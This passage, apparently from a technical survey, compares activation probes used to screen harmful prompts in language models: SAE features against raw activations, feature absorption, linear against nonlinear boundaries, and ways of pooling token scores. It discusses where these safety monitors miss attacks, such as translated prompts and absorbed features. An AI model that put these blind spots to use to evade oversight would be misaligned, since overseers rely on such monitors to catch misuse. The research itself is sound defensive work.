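Researchers had good reason to expect SAE features to make probes more accurate on unfamiliar data. A probe on one layer of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, enough to fit accidental patterns in a small training set, while a probe on 20 SAE features has only 20. If those features correspond to the right concepts, the smaller probe should also work on unfamiliar data.

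The first results, from Anthropic in 2024, were mildly encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic prompts to detect requests related to biological weapons. SAE features roughly matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on other synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on a set of human prompts. The clearest gain was on prompts translated into other languages or into encodings such as base64, where SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

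Google DeepMind's interpretability team got the opposite result on a similar task in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts, then tested them on other datasets and unseen jailbreaks. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of about 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but did worse than the raw-activation probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

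Part of the problem is that an SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of h, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that where SAE features did worse than raw activations, adding the residual h − ĥ, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct, closed the gap.

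A single task may happen to suit one method, so Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 datasets, ranging from grammar to news headlines. For each dataset, they tried five ordinary methods on raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

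The harder conditions, where they had expected SAEs to help, gave the same answer:

- **Scarce data.** With between 2 and 1,024 training examples, adding SAE probes brought no average improvement.
- **Class imbalance.** The same was true when positive examples made up anything from 5 to 95 percent of the data.
- **Noisy labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels and compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations, because noisy validation data could not be trusted to pick the best method. The SAE probe was no better.
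- **Shifted data.** On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations, logistic regression on raw activations usually did better.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier post by the same authors.

Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that Bricken and colleagues found an advantage for SAE features because of how they made the comparison. Bricken and colleagues took each SAE feature's highest value in the prompt, so a short harmful passage could still register. They did the same with each entry of the raw activations, but a single entry seldom means anything on its own, so its maximum is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 datasets. SAE probes that used maximum values beat ordinary probes on the last token in 19.6 percent of cases. That share fell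 to 8.7 percent when the ordinary methods also included a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.

The same doubt applies to the most favourable recent study. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used activations from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence in passages including single prompts and whole conversations. With ample training data, max-pooled SAE features outperformed a probe on the last token's raw activations. But max or average pooling made the raw-activation probe worse, and the comparison did not include a probe that learns which tokens matter. SAE features may have done better because they offered a better way to combine tokens.

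Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question about the passage, as in the suffix probe described earlier. This worked better than SAE features when labelled data were scarce. They recommend SAE features for a company that has the resources to train an SAE but not to run the extra text. Their own SAE had about half a million features and was trained on more than 136 billion tokens. In their experience, a much smaller moderation model fine-tuned on a larger dataset matches or slightly beats all of these methods.

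Evidence on how well SAE features generalize to other languages is mixed. Tillman and Mossing found that they generalized worse than raw activations in two of the four shifts tested, including the shift from English to other languages. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gain on translated prompts, but they had trained their SAE on extra biology text, which may have given it features that matched their task unusually well. In one failure that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French because it never fired on the French phrase.

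The number of features also affects accuracy. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained probes on four ordinary tasks: film review sentiment, product review sentiment, news topics, and emotions. The table gives average accuracy in percent for four of their eight models.

| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | All raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
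| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

Across the eight models, a probe on 20 features was 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than one on all the raw activations, and a probe on 100 features was 1 to 4 points less accurate. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs on only 5 million tokens, so larger SAEs might do better. Detecting harm could also need more or fewer features than these tasks. Tillman and Mossing found that 10 features were competitive for harassment, although about 1,000 worked best overall.

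### Feature absorption

SAE features can also fail to fire on some of the inputs they should detect, which matters particularly for a screen because it needs high recall. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that should detect the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

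The sparsity penalty can keep a general feature at zero on a word it should cover. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "short" as a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. When the model reads "short", its activation vector contains s + t. The SAE can rebuild this with two features, one for each direction, both with a value of 1. The penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature values, is then 2λ. Or the SAE can give the "short" feature the combined direction (s + t)/√2 and leave the general "starts with S" feature at zero. The "short" feature then needs a value of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower.

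Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example. A general concept appeared in 25 percent of samples, and a specific one appeared in 5 percent, always together with the general one. The SAE's feature for the general concept fired only when the specific concept was absent, so it missed a fifth of the cases it appeared to detect. The researchers also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had released.

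An SAE used in a harm screen might have a general feature for dangerous pathogens and a separate one for anthrax, and the general feature might not fire on prompts about anthrax. If the training set has no such prompts, the anthrax feature won't improve a k-sparse probe's training accuracy, so the probe will leave it out and miss those prompts in use. An ordinary probe avoids this problem because it does not depend on which SAE feature fires. In the "short" example, a probe with weights equal to s scores 1 on every word that starts with S, including "short", because s is part of each word's activation vector.

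Choosing more features helps only if the training data show which ones are needed. Changing the SAE doesn't solve the problem either. Chanin and colleagues found that very sparse SAEs tend to have features with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones have the reverse, and none matched an ordinary probe at recognizing first letters. Smith and colleagues say a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, has substantially reduced absorption. But Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on eight SAE designs, including this one, and found no statistically significant improvement from newer designs.

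### Are SAE features easier to check?

Sparse features can make a screen easier to check even if they don't make it more accurate. An SAE classifier's score is a sum of terms βᵢfᵢ plus the bias, so a reviewer can list the features that contributed most to a flag. Bricken and colleagues showed how readable a classifier built on such features can be, using a small decision tree rather than a linear classifier. Its three features fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens, on how to turn something into an aerosol, and on how to keep a pathogen viable. Most people could follow the tree's decisions, but such trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

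The list is useful only if the reviewer knows what each feature means. Researchers usually ask a language model to read passages where a feature fires and write a short description. Delisle and Tan tested such descriptions by having a second model use them to predict where the feature would fire. For randomly chosen features, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the models, where guessing would give 0.5. When the second model had to distinguish passages where the feature fired from passages where a similar one did, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.71. The descriptions give a rough idea of the topic but often fail to separate related features, which matters when a reviewer needs to know whether a prompt is about vaccines or weapons.

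Some feature descriptions are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other features have no single clear meaning. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which builds safety rules from SAE features related to jailbreaks, reports that many of these features respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to write unambiguous rules. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes interpreting individual features as "quite challenging", even for a model where its method needed only a few of them.

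The features can also change when someone retrains the SAE. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, on average only 3 of the 50 most important features had a match in another run, compared with about 90 percent in the two Gemma 2 models. The cause is a single very strong direction in some models' activations, which each SAE splits up differently. Removing that direction before training made the top features much more repeatable, but changed the average accuracy of 20-feature probes by less than one percentage point. An auditor who approves a list of important features should therefore check that the same features appear after retraining.

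Inspection has proved most useful for finding flaws in training data. Bricken and colleagues used it to find shortcuts that their classifiers had learned or could have learned, as did Smith and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one feature often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations, probably because the SAE was trained without the labels.

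But ordinary probes can reveal much of the same information. Kantamneni and colleagues also found the CoLA errors by looking at where logistic regression disagreed with the labels. For another dataset, they ran an ordinary probe meant to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's over 2.8 million tokens of general text. They read the highest-scoring passages and found that the probe responded mainly to punctuation. Reading passages takes more work than looking up a feature's description, and it shows the overall pattern a probe has learned but not which features led to a particular flag.

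*NExT-Guard* (2026) is closer to what a reviewer of live traffic would need, because it uses SAE features to screen text as it streams and can highlight the tokens on which unsafe features fired. *NExT-Guard* and *ConceptGuard* are research systems, whereas the probes that Anthropic and Google have described using with their own models work on raw activations. A cascade also reduces the need to explain each flag, because the second stage examines the text again. Inspection would help more with missed attacks, but a list of the features that fired cannot show which one should have fired.

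## What can a straight boundary not express, and how much accuracy does that cost?

A weighted sum gives each feature one fixed weight, so a feature always pushes the score in the same direction, whatever else the text contains. This is enough to detect many kinds of harm, including some that depend on a combination of features, but it fails when a feature is a bad sign in one context and a good sign in another.

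### Dangerous topic and operational detail

Suppose a classifier has two features, each either 0 or 1. The first, x₁, is 1 if a prompt is about a dangerous topic, such as a pathogen. The second, x₂, is 1 if the prompt asks for operational detail, such as quantities and steps for growing something. Only prompts that trigger both features are harmful. A student who asks how a pathogen spreads triggers only the first, and a baker who asks how to keep a sourdough starter alive triggers only the second.

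The classifier s = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 gets all four cases right. It scores 0.5 when both features are present, −0.5 when one is, and −1.5 when neither is. On a graph, the four cases are the corners of a square, and the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 separates the harmful corner from the other three.

This works because each feature is either 0 or 1. If x₁ counted dangerous words instead, a harmless encyclopaedia article with two of them and no operational detail would also score 0.5. In a weighted sum, a lot of one feature can make up for the absence of another. Capping each count at 1 prevents this in the example, but activations have no cap.

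### The exclusive-or pattern

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their computer systems and find weaknesses. Suppose a tester has permission to attack only one of two systems, A or B, and asks a chatbot for help. Let x₁ be 1 if the permission covers A and 0 if it covers B. Let x₂ be 1 if the request targets A and 0 if it targets B. The request is harmless when x₁ and x₂ match and harmful when they differ, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR).

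No linear classifier can represent it. To flag the harmful cases (score above 0) and pass the harmless ones, the weights would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Permission for B, target B: b ≤ 0
- Permission for A, target A: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0
- Permission for A, target B: w₁ + b > 0
- Permission for B, target A: w₂ + b > 0

Adding the inequalities for the two harmless cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, and adding those for the two harmful cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. These results contradict each other, so no choice of weights and bias classifies all four cases correctly.

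The harmful cases are at two opposite corners of the square, and the harmless cases are at the other two. If a straight boundary puts two points on the same side, every point between them is on that side too. The centre of the square lies between both pairs of opposite corners, so a straight boundary that classified all four corners correctly would have to classify the centre as both harmful and harmless, which is impossible.

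### Several kinds of harm at once

A similar conflict arises when one classifier has to cover different categories of harm. Suppose its four features are a pathogen, a laboratory procedure, network security and working code. A pathogen with a laboratory procedure is harmful, and so is network security with working code that breaks into a system. But a pathogen with working code may be an epidemiologist's outbreak simulation, and network security together with a laboratory procedure may come from a lab manager who wants to protect the computer that runs an incubator and has pasted in the procedure it follows.

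Each of the four features appears once in the two harmful pairs and once in the two harmless pairs, so the harmful pairs' scores add up to the same total as the harmless pairs' scores. The classifier therefore can't put both harmful pairs above the threshold and both harmless pairs below it. Adding fraud creates more conflicts, because an urgent, friendly message that asks someone to act today is typical of both a scam and a clinic's vaccination reminder.

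One remedy is to train a separate classifier for each category and use the highest score. In the example, the biology classifier adds the pathogen and procedure features and subtracts 1.5, and the cybersecurity classifier does the same with its own two features. The system flags a prompt if either score is above 0, which classifies all four pairs correctly. Two linear classifiers can also handle the penetration tester example, with scores of x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ − 0.5.

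The remedy still passes any harmful item whose features are an average of those of harmless items it passes, because each of its classifiers passes that average too. It also needs training examples labelled by category, and the classifiers' false alarms add up. If 14 classifiers each flag 0.1 percent of harmless traffic, together they could flag up to 1.4 percent.

### Why the limit matters less for activations

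A linear probe is linear only in the activations, which a language model computes from the text in many nonlinear steps. Suppose one step computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), a typical neural network operation, which gives 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. Adding h as a third feature makes the XOR pattern linearly separable, because the score x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5 is 0.5 when x₁ and x₂ differ and −0.5 when they match.

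Activations also have a great many dimensions, which makes it easier to separate any particular set of examples. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how much easier. Take N points in D dimensions, and suppose they are in general position, meaning that they don't line up by coincidence (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on, up to the number of dimensions). There are 2ᴺ ways to label them as harmful or harmless. The number that a linear classifier can reproduce is

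2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the missing two are the XOR pattern and its reverse.

When N is no more than D + 1, the formula gives all 2ᴺ labellings. A probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B has 333,312 inputs, far more than the 70,000 prompts in Anthropic's 2025 training set. If the activations were in general position, a linear probe on all layers could perfectly fit any labelling of those prompts, even a random one.

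Perfect accuracy on the training data would therefore be no evidence that such a probe had learned to recognize harm. It could separate thousands of matched and mismatched penetration tests by relying on accidental details of each prompt, then fail on the next one. The difficulty is then generalizing beyond the training data, which is one reason engineers use regularization.

A probe on a single layer has only 5,376 inputs, so it can reproduce half of all labellings of 10,754 points but almost none of the labellings of 70,000. If it separates 70,000 prompts well, the labels must correlate with something in the activations, although this could still be a shortcut such as topic or writing style.

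### When the model has not made the comparison

The probe benefits from h only if the model has computed something like it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors compare a case with the rule that governs it. A company that keeps personal data for 400 days breaks a rule requiring deletion within 90 days, but the same conduct may be fine under another rule. The benchmark pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios so that, as in XOR, neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the correct answer.

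Every fast detector tested failed, including a linear readout of activations and several guard models, which are language models trained as classifiers. Only step-by-step reasoning succeeded. Some of the guard models, such as Llama Guard 3, do not take the rule as input, so they could not have passed. Latent Policy Guard does, and it identified the right clause 91 to 95 percent of the time. Yet replacing that clause with one that allowed the conduct barely changed its verdict.

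A guard model is highly nonlinear and could easily represent an XOR pattern, so its failure suggests that replacing a linear probe with a more flexible one would not be enough. The detector also has to learn to make the comparison. In the penetration tester's case, a first-pass screen could avoid the problem by escalating every request to attack a system and leaving the second stage to check the permission.

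### How much does a curved boundary gain?

To measure how much accuracy a straight boundary loses, we need to compare linear and nonlinear classifiers that use the same activations and differ as little as possible apart from the boundary. The Gemini study doesn't isolate the boundary's effect, because Kramár and colleagues also varied how their probes combine tokens.

A cleaner comparison comes from Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, who classified harmful prompts. They averaged each prompt's activations at one layer into a single vector z, then trained several classifiers on it. Their own design starts with an ordinary linear probe and adds terms that multiply activations together:

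P(z) = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction, and each λₖᵣ is a learned weight. A single squared term is enough for the penetration tester, because (x₁ − x₂)² is 1 when the permission and the target differ and 0 when they match.

Learned directions keep the classifier small. For Gemma 3 27B, giving every pair of activations its own weight would take about 29 million weights, and every triple about 155 billion. The fifth-degree polynomial with learned directions has 1.38 million weights in total, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

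Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, freeze it, and then add one polynomial degree at a time. Each degree corrects the ones before it, and the classifier can stop after any of them. In one mode, it stops when the estimated probability of harm falls below a threshold τ or rises above 1 − τ, so it computes further terms only for unclear prompts. This often performed as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe. The saving hardly matters in practice, though, because even the full polynomial needs only about 2.8 million operations per prompt.

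The data came from WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many written to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training prompts for validation. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs. The neural network has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Neural network, test | Polynomial, test |
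|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |

On the test prompts, the polynomial gained at most 1.35 points over the linear probe. On Qwen3 all three classifiers were level, even though the polynomial had beaten the linear probe by almost 2 points on the validation prompts. Much of what the extra terms captured about the training collection did not help on the test set. Both the linear probe and the polynomial scored between 9 and 13 points lower on test than on validation, a drop many times larger than the difference made by the choice of boundary.

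The gap is larger in some categories than on average. For Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. The whole test set has only 1,700 prompts, so each category has few prompts and the estimates are uncertain.

The gap was also wider on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts not used in training. The linear probe caught 78.7 percent of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5 percent of those labelled harmless, while the polynomial caught 82.2 percent and flagged 8.0 percent. This result comes from one layer of one model, and some of the prompts labelled harmless are sexual or violent enough that a flag seems reasonable.

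Sadhu and colleagues also found a small difference on ordinary compliance cases, without the crossed rules. Their linear readout, which needs only ten labelled pairs of examples for each type of rule, had an AUROC of 0.952, while a small neural network on the same activations had 0.966. Word counts alone reached 0.896, so they are enough for much of this task.

Oldfield and colleagues argue that polynomials are easier to interpret than neural networks because the amount each pair of activations adds to the score can be calculated. Their example is a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, which the classifier scored at 18.11 when it stopped after the second degree. The pairs that contributed most added about 0.005 each. The calculation is exact, but the explanation consists of millions of tiny contributions, and they acknowledge that the combinations have no obvious meaning to a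 person.

### Several flat boundaries

A classifier can also combine several straight boundaries. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) enclose the harmless activations in a polytope, a shape whose flat sides are called facets. They flag any item that falls outside at least one facet, which is equivalent to using the highest of several linear scores, but the examples don't need category labels. Training only requires each harmful example to fall outside at least one facet, while harmless examples have to stay inside all of them.

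Some facets specialized without any category labels. One responded strongly to words about kidnapping, for instance, and another to words about bullying.

The method was tested on BeaverTails, a collection of question-and-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm, so these classifiers judge whole exchanges. The table gives percent accuracy on all the data combined.

| Model | One facet | Polytope | Neural network |
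|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.2 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 80.2 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 79.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 |

Extra facets added 0.8 to 2.0 points, and a neural network of similar size added another 1.7 to 2.8. But even the one-facet version first passes its input through a trained nonlinear layer with 16,384 outputs, so it can already represent curved boundaries in the original activations. A plain linear probe, which lacks this layer, might do worse.

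The differences within single categories look larger but are less reliable. On Llama 2, going from one facet to the full polytope raised accuracy from 55.0 to 75.5 percent on misinformation and from 60.0 to 93.0 percent on animal abuse. But on animal abuse, one facet reached 93.5 percent with Qwen2 and exactly 50.0 percent in every run with Ministral. A classifier that gave every item the same label would also score 50 percent on balanced data, so the Ministral result looks like a training failure rather than a limit of a straight boundary. On drug abuse and financial crime, one facet tied the full polytope for two of the three models. These ties need caution too, because for eight of the 14 categories the paper lists identical polytope accuracies, and identical variation between runs, for Llama 2 and Ministral, which is probably a copying error.

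Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, replaced the nonlinear layer with an SAE and trained a separate polytope for each category. With activations from Qwen3.5 9B, two planes worked best in 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99 percent. They take this as a sign that each category's boundary is simple once the features are sparse. A single plane may be enough for some categories, but they never tried one. Their method sorts the harmful examples into clusters and chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are, which can only be measured with two or more clusters.

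Their results also show roughly how much accuracy is lost when one model covers all categories. The separate classifiers averaged about 97 percent accuracy over the 13 categories with results, while a single model trained on everything, with 36 planes, averaged about 93 percent on the same categories. But the researchers tested each separate classifier only on its own category and on harmless exchanges, so the 97 percent figure leaves out false alarms from the other classifiers. In a related set of single-category classifiers, the average false positive rate was 3.3 percent. If their errors never overlapped, fourteen of those would together flag about 46 percent of harmless exchanges. In practice many errors would overlap, but a company would still need to raise the thresholds and accept more misses.

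The related set used cones instead of planes. A cone flags activations within a certain angle of a chosen direction, and at 90 degrees its boundary becomes a plane. In the single model for all categories, cones raised overall accuracy from 94.0 to 95.6 percent. Uehara and colleagues attribute the weaker result for planes to weights of very unequal size, which the cone version rescales, so the gain may have little to do with the curved boundary. A quarter of the cones had also opened to 90 degrees, which made their boundaries flat.

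### Rules over detected elements

A person can also write the combinations by hand. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize 23 elements in a model's activations, such as creating content, making a threat, building trust or posing as a human. Rules then combine the elements that appear during a conversation. The phishing rule, for example, requires content creation and at least one of three other elements: an instruction to click on something, an instruction to hand something over, or personal information.

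Eight of the nine rules in the study can be rewritten as a weighted sum with a threshold. The phishing rule, for example, is the same as giving content creation a weight of 3 and each of the other three elements a weight of 1, then flagging totals of 4 or more. The exception is the rule for romance scams, which requires emotional engagement, one element from a list of instructions and payment methods, and either building trust or posing as a human. When emotional engagement is present, "buy" with building trust satisfies the rule, as does "click" with posing as a human. "Buy" with "click" does not, and neither does building trust with posing as a human. The two pairs that satisfy the rule contain the same four elements as the two that don't, so no weighted sum can separate them.

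Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on synthetic conversations of 7 to 18 exchanges, including harmless ones on closely related topics. With Mistral 7B as the guarded model, the system's false positive rate averaged less than half a percent. A classifier trained to recognize the nine misuse categories directly averaged 7 percent, and it flagged 35 percent of the harmless conversations related to phishing.

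The rules don't explain all of the system's advantage over the comparison classifier. That classifier trained only on harmful conversations, so it learned to tell phishing from romance scams but had no examples of harmless help with an email. The element detector learned from different data, and it is a recurrent neural network that reads tokens in sequence, so the system as a whole is not linear. The system's low false positive rate also depended on which conversations were tested. It flagged 8.8 percent of harmless conversations in UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot dialogues.

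## How should scores for single tokens be combined into one verdict?

A probe scores each token separately, but the system has to make one decision about the whole prompt or exchange. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one. In Anthropic's 2025 comparison, changing only this rule moved a linear probe from last place to above two of the four dedicated classifiers.

Training poses the reverse problem, because the labels cover whole prompts or exchanges. A harmful answer contains many harmless words, and nobody marks which words are harmful. *Safe responses matter* (2026), which trains output classifiers for models that handle images as well as text, treats this as multiple-instance learning, where each label belongs to a bag of items and the classifier has to learn which items account for it.

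### Averages hide harm and maximums pick up noise

Suppose a probe scores harmless tokens at −2 and harmful ones at 3, and the system flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. If a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens, its average is (980 × −2 + 20 × 3)/1,000 = −1.9, so the system passes it. If the same passage sits in a million tokens of computer code, the average is −1.9999, against −2 for code with nothing harmful in it. Ordinary variation between texts would be much larger than that difference, so no threshold could separate code that contains the passage from code that doesn't.

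Taking the highest score instead gives 3 in both cases, and the system flags both. But a single odd token can then get a harmless text flagged. If the name of a pathogen in a crossword clue scores 5, the crossword ranks above the real attack. Such false alarms are more likely in long texts. Suppose one harmless token in 30,000 scores above 2 by accident. A 200-token prompt has less than a 1 percent chance of containing such a token, while a million-token prompt contains about 33.

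### The pooling rules

Most rules in use are compromises between these two. Let sₜ = w·xₜ + b be the probe's score at token t, where xₜ is the token's activation vector, and let T be the number of tokens.

- Mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T)/T.
- Exponential moving average with maximum: eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁, starting from e₀ = 0. The verdict is the highest eₜ.
- Rolling window: rₜ is the average of the latest M scores, and the verdict is the highest rₜ.
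- Attention: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + a_Ts_T, where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ)/[exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·x_T)]. The vector q is learned separately from w, so the probe can learn which tokens matter as well as what they indicate. A simpler version, the softmax rule, uses sₜ in place of q·xₜ.
- MultiMax: the highest value of v₁·yₜ over all tokens, plus the highest value of v₂·yₜ, and so on. Each v is a separate set of weights, called a head, and yₜ is the activation vector after it has passed through a small neural network.

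The table applies the rules that need only the scores to the invented example, with α = 0.5 and a window of 10 tokens.

| Rule | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Same passage in a million tokens | Harmless text of 1,000 tokens with one score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.90 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Softmax | 1.76 | −1.99 | 1.66 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Moving average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Rolling window | 3 | 3 | −1.3 |

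Only the rolling window puts all three texts on the right side of 0. The softmax rule gives each harmful token about 150 times the weight of a harmless one, which is enough in a text of a thousand tokens but far too little in one of a million. The moving average wrongly flags the text with the stray token because, at α = 0.5, it puts 94 percent of its weight on the latest four tokens. In real text, a harmless paragraph about vaccines can raise the scores of many neighbouring tokens together, and a window then helps less.

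All of these rules can run while the answer streams. A maximum only has to be updated when a new score exceeds it. With attention, every new token changes all the earlier weights, but Kramár and colleagues show that the server needs to store only the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight for each head. The new average is A + β(s − A), where A is the old average, s is the new token's score and β is the new token's share of the total weight.

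The suffix probe described earlier avoids pooling by reading a single token, but its added question also helps probes that pool. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested several pooling rules on malicious prompts and found that a suffix improved all of them. For attention probes, the average gain was 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The best wording for the suffix differed between rules.

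Changing the pooling rule after training can hurt performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token of each text, then scored each text by the maximum over all its tokens. AUROC fell in all six cases, by as much as 0.10 for a truthfulness probe. Because the probes weren't trained on earlier tokens, this is evidence against pooling differently at test time than in training, but not against using the maximum in general.

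### Training a streaming probe on labels for whole exchanges

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how Anthropic trained its all-layer linear probe, here on Claude Sonnet 4, to judge an answer before it is finished. For each training exchange, the method works as follows:

1. It computes a score sₜ at every token.
2. It averages the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which gives rₜ. A single token with a freak score can no longer make the exchange look harmful.
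3. It compares each window with the label of the whole exchange, using the logistic regression loss with p = σ(rₜ).
4. It adds up these losses with the weights exp(rₜ)/[sum of exp(r) over all windows], so that the windows the probe finds most suspicious count most.

The last step solves a problem with harmless openings. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The paragraph is then labeled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. With equal weights, the probe's best estimate is a 0.5 probability that the paragraph is harmful, although nothing in it is.

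Two invented exchanges illustrate the effect of the weights. The harmful one has 100 windows that score −4, all from its harmless opening, and 10 that score 4. The harmless one has 109 windows that score −4 and one false alarm that scores 4.

| Exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a long harmless opening | 3.65 | 0.03 |
| Harmless, with one false alarm | 0.05 | 3.88 |

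With equal weights, the loss would penalize the probe for correctly scoring the opening as harmless and barely penalize the false alarm. The softmax weights reverse this, which suits a streaming system, where one confident flag is enough to stop the answer. Because the weights always add up to one, the probe still incurs a loss if it scores every window of a harmful exchange as harmless. The highest of those low scores gets the most weight, and training pushes it up.

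Anthropic's researchers replace the window with an exponential moving average once the probe is in use. The server then stores one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try training with the moving average, because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

The test of these choices used about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, all from attackers whose work was not in the training data. The threshold for each version of the probe was set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat. The most attacks succeeded when the probe had neither the window nor the softmax weights. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Reading every layer also helped.

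Two other losses did worse. One scored each point in the exchange by the highest probability reached so far, similar to how a streaming system works. Each training step then corrects only the highest-scoring position, so learning can stall. The other loss started with ordinary per-token predictions and gradually changed to the running maximum.

The finished probe stopped more of these attacks than a classifier built from a small internal language model, and nearly as many as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier did.

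### Isolated keywords

Those false alarms may come partly from the training method. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that the softmax weights let a few alarming words dominate, so the probe learns to detect alarming vocabulary. Adding harmless scientific conversations to the training data had not fixed this. The team, which includes Anthropic researchers, kept the linear probe and the 16-token window but changed the processing that follows.

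The Top-K rule averages the eight highest-scoring windows in an exchange and applies the loss to that average. A low loss therefore requires several high-scoring windows in a harmful exchange and low scores even for the top eight in a harmless one. One long sentence can be enough to meet the requirement for a harmful exchange, because neighbouring 16-token windows share 15 tokens and eight in a row cover only 23. A second change adds a penalty when window scores vary a lot within a harmless exchange. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made results worse, since real harm often comes in separate bursts.

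He and colleagues compared this method with earlier ones on the same activations. The table gives results for chemical weapons, with harmless examples from seven sources such as chemistry exams and ordinary chatbot conversations. The measure is log-space AUROC in percent, averaged over the seven sources.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7 | 48.8 |
| Softmax | 67.0 | 63.6 |
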